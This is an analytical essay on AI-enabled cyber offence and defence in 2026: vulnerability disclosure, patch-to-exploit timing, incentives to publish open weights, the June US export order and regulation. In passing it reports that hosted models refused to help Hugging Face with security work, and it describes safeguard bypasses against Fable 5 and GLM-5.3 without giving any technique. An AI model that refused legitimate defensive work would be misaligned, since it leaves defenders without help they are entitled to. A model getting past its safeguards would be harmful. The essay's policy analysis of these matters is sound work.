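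The security expert Bruce Schneier complained after the May report that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The first complaint is fair, but the second is harder to satisfy because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Software researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each report on the ledger so that people can later check that the contents haven't changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for high and critical flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers to write a fix, but it leaves users exposed if the fix isn't ready.

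### Why maintainers can't keep up

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, while others asked for all the reports at once. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner, launched by Anthropic in October, that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. These reports skip the queue at the security firms, but the maintainers have to check them.

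The quality of the reports therefore matters. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, had worse results with a batch of 45 reports. Of the first 34 he reviewed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but low-severity, and nine still needed assessment. The two results measure different things, because the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer considers it harmless or doesn't intend to fix it. curl is also unusually well tested, so other projects may get more from the scanner. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a group of findings as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

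Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set out a simple model of these costs. The cost of each accepted fix is the total spent on generating candidates, checking them, preparing patches and reviewing the result, divided by the number of candidates that are genuine:

cost per fix = (generating + checking + preparing + reviewing) ÷ (candidates × share genuine)

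Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $10 each, and half are real. Checking each candidate takes $100 of someone's time, and preparing and reviewing each fix costs another $800. The total is $510,000 for 500 fixes, or $1,020 per fix. If the model were free to run, the cost per fix would fall only to $1,000. If instead only a quarter of the candidates were real, it would rise to $1,240, mostly because of the time spent checking false ones. A model that is better at finding flaws therefore helps busy maintainers little unless it also produces evidence and patches they can trust.

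Companies that can pay people to fix their own code have done much better. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 for a single version, Firefox 150. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April. Mozilla connected the model to its existing systems for removing duplicates, testing patches and preparing releases.

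Defenders achieved some of this speed without a restricted model. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than its open-source work largely because the customers were repairing their own code. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. The open-source dashboard leaves out repairs Glasswing's partners make to their own products, so it understates the programme's output by an unknown amount.

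### More flaws, and how many attackers use

The number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

If the share holds steady while the total doubles, attackers are using about twice as many different flaws. But Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws in the first half of the year was not growing compared with the year before. Either exploitation grew in the second half, or the share in early 2026 was lower than usual. Neither number measures damage, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

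VulnCheck also tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, and the flaws may well be less useful to attackers than Anthropic's warnings implied. But the number could also be low because the programme got flaws fixed before attackers noticed them. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, particularly since most of Anthropic's findings are still secret.

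### How a patch helps attackers

Publishing a fix endangers people who haven't installed it, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks. The WannaCry malware began spreading in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 study by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

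Anthropic measured how much models shorten this time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave several Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. The fixes had appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before the release of a Firefox version containing them. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight in roughly 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 built two.

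The researchers chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders: it downloads updates automatically, while many business systems take weeks or months to get theirs. They also tested 21 flaws in Windows, where the source code is secret and the work is harder. Mythos Preview turned eight of these into complete exploits that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model completed one. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

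These results have limits. Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards, tested the browser engine separately from the full browser, and chose Windows flaws that are useful only to someone who already has access to the computer. An exploit is also only one part of an attack. But the experiments show that the delay between a patch and an exploit, which used to give defenders much of their time to install updates, can shrink to a few hours.

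Defenders with early access can find old flaws before attackers do, and those repairs last. But a head start can achieve only so much, because each new patch leaves a gap before customers install it, and by September anyone could download GLM-5.3 to help exploit that gap. Finding more flaws also means releasing more patches. The average number of published fixes that a customer hasn't yet installed equals the rate at which fixes arrive multiplied by the average time the customer takes to install them. With 100 fixes a month and a one-month delay, about 100 known flaws are open at any time. If the supplier releases 300 a month, the customer has to install them within ten days to keep the number at 100.

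Some suppliers have sped up their updates. Mozilla, for example, moved its smaller Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting answer is to have fewer flaws in the first place, for instance by rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, but that would take far longer than five months.

### Whether wide access favours defence

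Joshua Saxe thinks restricting models like Mythos hurts defenders more than attackers, who could already break into most organisations without them. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he recalls that whenever his employers hired people to test their defences, the testers got in to an alarming degree. With the best models, an overstretched security team might eventually have a hundred AI agents for each engineer. Building those tools will take start-ups, students and independent researchers as well as large companies, and restricting a model excludes many of them.

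Saxe also notes that people raised similar fears about strong encryption in the 1990s, and later about Metasploit and Kali Linux, free toolkits for testing whether systems can be broken into. Each time, he argues, those who expected defenders to benefit were right. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because using those toolkits took a fair amount of skill, whereas an AI agent can do much of the work itself.

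Defenders' greater numbers, which Saxe also emphasises, help more with finding flaws than with installing fixes. If a thousand people examine the same open-source program, one of them may find a flaw, and a single fix can serve everybody. But each organisation has to install that fix on its own machines, and an attacker can look for organisations that haven't.

Saxe's strongest point is that defenders should use AI mainly to fix the problems that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administration pages, missing two-step login, out-of-date software and accounts with too many privileges. The NCSC's account of the autumn supports him, since the AI agents it described exploited familiar weaknesses. Glasswing concentrated on unknown flaws, so much of its work did not address those attacks. But Saxe's claim that AI had caused no crisis needs updating, because he made it in July, before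 the autumn's rise.

Ordinary hosted models can already help with this kind of cleanup. Brockman asked ChatGPT, running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many of the problems probably weren't exploitable on their own, and a static personal site is much simpler than a hospital network, but Brockman didn't have to pass a vetting process to use the model.

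In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, defends giving the company's strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. He wrote the essay after the break-in at Hugging Face, which he attributes to OpenAI's own models and after which OpenAI concluded that it had underestimated them. He argues that because open-weight models soon catch up with the strongest closed ones, organisations have little time to find their weaknesses before attackers do. In the longer run he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because models can learn to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that some programs are secure. OpenAI sells tools for this work, so he has a reason to want companies to hurry.

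Critics of wide release accept that defenders may win eventually but worry about the years before that. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said that Mythos would "clearly benefit the offense" if anyone could use it immediately. Operators of critical infrastructure can't shut down their systems every week or two to install updates, and some systems run for months or years without stopping. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, added that some old software is no longer supported by its maker, and the programmers who wrote it have left. A model can find a flaw in such software, but there may be nobody to release a patch.

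Medical devices have similar problems. Xiao and colleagues note that many have fixed maintenance schedules or run software that only the manufacturer can change. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says many essential services lack the staff or budget to act, and asks governments to help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities. Where owners can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, the letter recommends other protections. For example, isolating a vulnerable machine from the internet can keep many attackers away from an unpatched flaw.

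The two sides disagree partly because they have different organisations in mind. Wide access probably favours a software company that can search its code, write a fix and send it to users within days, but it probably favours attackers when the target is a small water utility with ten-year-old controllers. Three security organisations predicted in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Neither five months of restriction nor a free copy of Mythos Preview would have solved the problem for the slowest of them.

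### Who gets left out

Restricting a model also gives its developer power over other companies. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Several launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller rivals. Anthropic also learns about serious flaws in other people's software and decides which to report first. Buchanan compared this to how the US government decides whether to disclose vulnerabilities it finds. He praised the attempt but expected it to be "real tough" for a private company. A large store of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for theft.

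Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work. It has also tried to reach smaller defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, and Kovacs reports that 11 firms will bring Claude to people who defend industrial systems. Price is another barrier, because once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6.

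A small hospital can benefit from Mythos Preview without having access to it. When Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to fix a product, the hospital gets the same patch as everyone else. This is the best argument for starting with large suppliers, and it applies to any software that a partner maintains. But the hospital still has to install the patches, and they don't help with its forgotten accounts, badly configured servers or specialised equipment from a manufacturer outside the programme.

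## Whether governments and developers could have limited access together

No company acting alone could have kept hacking skill like Mythos Preview's from criminals for long, because a competitor could publish an equally good model, but all the companies together could have done so for as long as none of them published. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and fishing fleets face it too. A boat that stays in port loses a day's catch and saves few fish, but if every boat fishes less, the stock recovers and they all do better.

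A small example shows why developers might all publish even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models and each earns 5 units a year while both withhold their weights. If one publishes alone, it takes business worth 3 units from the other. Once either publishes, criminals have the model, and their attacks cost each developer 2 units, for instance through damage to its own systems and stricter regulation. A second publication does no further damage. The table lists A's earnings first.

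| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A publishes** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

A earns more by publishing, whatever B does. If B withholds, A earns 6 by publishing and 5 by withholding. If B publishes, A earns 3 by publishing and 0 by withholding. B is in the same position, so both publish and earn 3 each, although they could have earned 5 each if both had withheld. The table leaves out the losses of the attacks' victims, which neither developer has to pay.

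Real developers don't all face these payoffs. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models, so they would lose money by giving the weights away. Z.ai and Moonshot AI have more to gain, since free weights attract users who might never have tried a less familiar company's service. An agreement would mainly have to change the incentives of developers like these.

### What would change the calculation

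Liability is the most direct way to discourage publication. If a publisher had to pay a penalty of more than 1 unit, publishing alone would earn less than joint restraint. But with any penalty below 3 units, a developer that expects its rival to publish will still publish. With a penalty of 2, for example, a developer should withhold only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. A penalty above 3 makes withholding the better choice whatever the rival does. However, courts would struggle to trace an attack to a model running on a criminal's own computer, and the developer might be in another country.

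Verification matters most when penalties are moderate, because it gives each developer a reason to trust the others. Detecting publication is easy, since nobody can publish weights in secret. Agreeing on which models are too capable to publish is harder. Developers and governments would need a shared threshold, such as completing a certain cyber range or building exploits at a certain rate, and someone to test models against it. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 a few days before its planned publication, so outsiders can do this even for a Chinese model. The threshold would also need a safety margin, because other people can make a published model more capable by training it further.

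Governments can also use their control of chips and hosting. If the big hosting companies refused to run untested models, a developer that published one would lose many of its honest customers, who are the main source of its gain. In the example, if that gain fell from 3 units to 1, a developer publishing alone would earn 4, less than the 5 it would earn from joint restraint. Criminals could still run the weights on other machines, but the developer would have less reason to publish them.

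Companies can't simply arrange all this among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.

An agreement could still be useful if some developers didn't join. Suppose ten developers would each take 12 months on average to publish a model of a certain strength, with the same chance of publishing each month. The first model would appear after about five weeks on average. If nine developers held back, the average would be 12 months. The remaining developer might move faster to win the customers the others had given up, so the real delay could be shorter. Preventing release permanently is much harder because every developer would have to keep its promise. If each of the ten has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

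### The order of June 2026

The US government tried to restrict two models in 2026 without such an agreement. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation with developers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a think-tank essay, describes an arrangement in which the federal government screens selected models for up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

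Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

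The government never published the order, but a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters obtained the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. Citing Reuters, Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models.

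Lawyers found the legal basis surprising. Commerce had often used this kind of letter to tell chip companies privately that they needed a licence for particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that nobody had used one this broadly before, and that the administration had until then praised itself for leaving AI models alone. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

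According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the department was for the first time counting a model as a controlled technology in its own right, separately from the weights and source code behind it. It was also treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department the power to treat remote access as an export. A legal software company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

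Anthropic complied but objected that the reported technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The company was not a neutral judge of the evidence, since it had lost its main product overnight, but its later tests on weaker models supported its claim that other models could find the same flaws.

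On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the same day. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed this publicly. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline, while some foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

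Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### Whom the order kept out

Unskilled attackers lost almost nothing because of the order. Fable 5 had already been passing most suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale, so someone who wanted an exploit could get about the same help on 13 June as on 11 June. The order made more difference to attackers skilled enough to jailbreak Fable 5 for tasks that Opus 4.8 couldn't do. AISI's specialists had managed this for some multi-step tasks in about two days, though no public evidence shows that any criminal had this kind of access. Mythos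 5 had never been open to the public, so an attacker would have had to steal a partner's access to use it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while both of Anthropic's models were still offline. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists it as an open-weight model under the MIT licence, so attackers anywhere could download and keep it. GLM-5.2 was far too weak at building exploits to replace Mythos 5, so its release does not prove that the order was pointless. It was a much better replacement for the kind of help described in the Amazon report, which weaker models could also give.

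Defenders certainly lost something when Anthropic's partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the partners could presumably still use Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes a security researcher who used leading models to anticipate new kinds of attack and feared that restrictions would leave defenders less prepared. But restricting one company's products mostly moves its customers elsewhere. In the same period, OpenAI made its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that model beat Mythos 5 on some important tests.

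The order also did little to improve the incentives in the payoff table. Commerce could switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic had kept control of it, but it could not switch off a model that people had already downloaded. If developers expect more orders like this one, hosting a model becomes riskier than publishing it. But the episode may have made voluntary cooperation more credible, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what could happen to a company the government distrusted. The government may therefore be able to coordinate the leading American developers, at least for a few weeks.

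### What the law says about published weights

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who publish weights under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

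Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties whether or not they publish the weights. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists cyber offence among the risks to assess. The Act's duties also apply to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

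The Act doesn't make clear how a developer could reduce the risk from a model that is good at hacking once its weights are public. No known safeguard reliably holds up against a determined user, so a strict reading would in effect ban releasing the weights of models above some level of hacking skill, while a lenient one would require little more than paperwork. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but by then people will have copies. It is also debatable which models belong in the Act's systemic-risk category. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, argues for including a protein-design model, partly because an open version is available to people with few resources.

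The United States has no general federal ban on publishing a capable model's weights. In 2024 the NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged them. The Biden administration issued an export rule on model weights in January 2025, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

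Two bipartisan bills from the summer of 2026 would change the rules for large developers. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes one of them, the FRONTIER Act, as a national version of laws in California and New York. Developers would have to publish safety plans and report on their models and serious incidents, and the government could order an emergency shutdown. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would enforce the law, and states could no longer make their own. The full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An early analysis concluded that the bill would not end open-weight releases but that the regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz had not yet studied the full text and withheld judgement.

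The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers, with fines of about $20 million a day. It covers only hosted models, since nobody can build such a switch into weights that people run on their own computers. Mowshowitz supports the bill but notes that open models "are effectively getting special treatment by virtue of being inherently unsafe". If Congress passed it, a developer could avoid the requirement by releasing a model's weights, even though that makes the model harder to control.

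American officials have been more willing to act against Chinese developers than against open-weight models in general. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser accused the company of large-scale distillation from American models, and the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were possible. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the government to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which limits what American firms may sell to them. That could slow the companies' next models, but it wouldn't remove copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

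China's main rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public and deal largely with content. Its government has promoted AI as a public good for all humanity, and its companies have had commercial reasons to publish their models. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. By July 2026, according to reports that Uren cites, Beijing was considering export controls on AI technology that would include open weights. Uren thinks the Chinese government will not tolerate increasingly dangerous models on the open internet for long, and suspects that frequent releases of very capable ones are coming to an end. Any such controls did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 five weeks later.

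### Whether Z.ai's hold shows a shared norm

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for exactly two weeks. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German news site KIberblick, reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August and are not under the MIT licence. Z.ai used that licence for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The difference hardly matters for security, because criminals ignore licence terms.

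Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, called this a first for a Chinese lab, in a remark that eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* takes from Reuters. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports that he also saw it as a sign that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated". Concordia AI has ties to Z.ai, having worked with it on a risk framework, but the claim that this was a first is easy to check, and nobody seems to have produced an earlier case.

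While it held the model back, Z.ai gave defenders access first, warned about the model's hacking skill, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Nobody is known to have forced it to do so. A Chinese competitor had therefore adopted, at least in outline, a practice that American developers had used since GPT-2.

Z.ai's two-week hold changed little about when attackers got the model. Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing it, apparently without citing safety, so Z.ai's hold was only three days longer than a competitor's ordinary release schedule. The model's safeguards were also weak after the two weeks. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in most of their tests, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

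Z.ai may have had other motives. The US government was threatening sanctions and the Chinese government was reportedly considering controls, so a visible precaution could help with both. Announcing that a model is almost too dangerous to release is also good publicity, as critics said of OpenAI in 2019. But norms often begin with mixed motives, and a company that has once delayed a release for safety will find it harder to dismiss that reason next time. The delay is good evidence that a norm of announcing and testing dangerous skills can spread between countries, but weak evidence that Chinese developers would accept a norm of withholding weights, because Z.ai promised from the start to release them.

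### The choices that might lead to a major attack

The Belfer Center's *Pre-mortem*, published on 15 October 2026, imagines that a major AI-enabled attack has happened and looks for the decisions that contributed to it. Co-author Stephen Casper defined such an attack in an interview as terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). Most of the hacking of 2026 would not meet this definition, because ransomware gangs and spies are after money or secrets, and few of their attacks do close to a billion dollars of damage.

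The Belfer Center study examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, and there are already plausible examples of each. Developers choose how thoroughly to test a model and whether to publish its weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 despite its weak safeguards. Distributors, such as model-sharing sites and hosting companies, decide what to carry and whom to serve. Hugging Face carries thousands of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Governments decide whether to require testing and how much to spend on defence. The Stimson Center essay reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million in the same year that it was restricting Anthropic's models on cybersecurity grounds.

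The study ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. One, as Casper described it, is that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack using stolen weights, or a closed model whose safeguards were good by the standards of the time, would count against it. The prediction is harder to falsify than it sounds, because any closed model that helped terrorists would look poorly guarded afterwards. Recording in advance which models' safeguards count as poor, for instance by how long AISI's specialists need to break them, would make it a better test.

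If the prediction is right, both kinds of failure would result from choices a developer could have made differently. This supports the view that such an attack isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that every developer will choose well.

### Restricting open weights by law

The main argument for legal limits is that publishing weights is permanent and that any resulting harm falls largely on other people. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and easily. He expected that open models would soon be able to do the kind of hacking that OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Mowshowitz adds that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model, no matter what the government decides, and prevent catastrophic cyberattacks with such models. A legal limit would at least put hosted and open models under the same rules, which neither the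 June order nor the Kill Switch Act does.

Opponents reply that an American ban would bind American developers and honest American companies, while Chinese developers could keep publishing models and criminals could keep downloading them. The Stimson Center essay predicted at the end of June that an open model as capable as Mythos would be available within a year. Two months later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The essay concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but argues that the time and money spent keeping models from bad actors would do more good if spent on faster patching and stronger infrastructure. Governments could do both, although the proposed cut to CISA suggests they may not.

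Poorer countries often prefer open models because they cost less and people can adapt them to local languages and needs. If a ban stops American developers from offering them, those countries will build on Chinese models, according to the essay, and the United States will lose influence over how the world uses AI. Uren opposes a ban on foreign open-weight models because American companies already use them. These models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and are good at security work, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it.

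Openness also matters for research. Scientists can repeat an experiment exactly only if they can keep the same model, and a developer can change or withdraw a hosted one at any time. Much of the research on making open models safer, including the experiments with filtered training data, requires access to weights. Mowshowitz rightly rejects most of the comparison with open-source software, which supporters sometimes use to argue that open models are safer because many people can inspect them. Nobody can yet read billions of weights and correct a mistake the way a programmer can with source code.

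Others value open weights for the independence they give. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes them as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and compares the choice to one between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". It also accepts that open weights let criminals do as they like. Under the June order, foreign customers lost Fable 5 in one evening because of a letter they couldn't read. A hospital or ministry outside the United States now has a reason to prefer a weaker model that nobody can switch off. Concentrating control in a few companies and agencies carries similar risks inside the United States.

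Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter in favour of open-weight models in the summer of 2026, and cheap models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX later signed it too, but Mowshowitz considers the letter meaningless because they gave up nothing by signing. On the other side, Uren reports that a source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. A ban would remove the laboratories' cheapest competitors.

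These objections are strongest against a ban by one country on all capable open models, and weaker against a rule that restricts only models above a measured level of hacking skill and lets vetted researchers study the withheld weights. But such a rule would need China's participation, because Chinese developers publish the open models closest to that level. The Chinese government's reported interest in export controls makes its participation less far-fetched than it seemed in 2025, although a government that restricts exports to protect its own technology may still refuse outside inspections or a threshold set with the United States.
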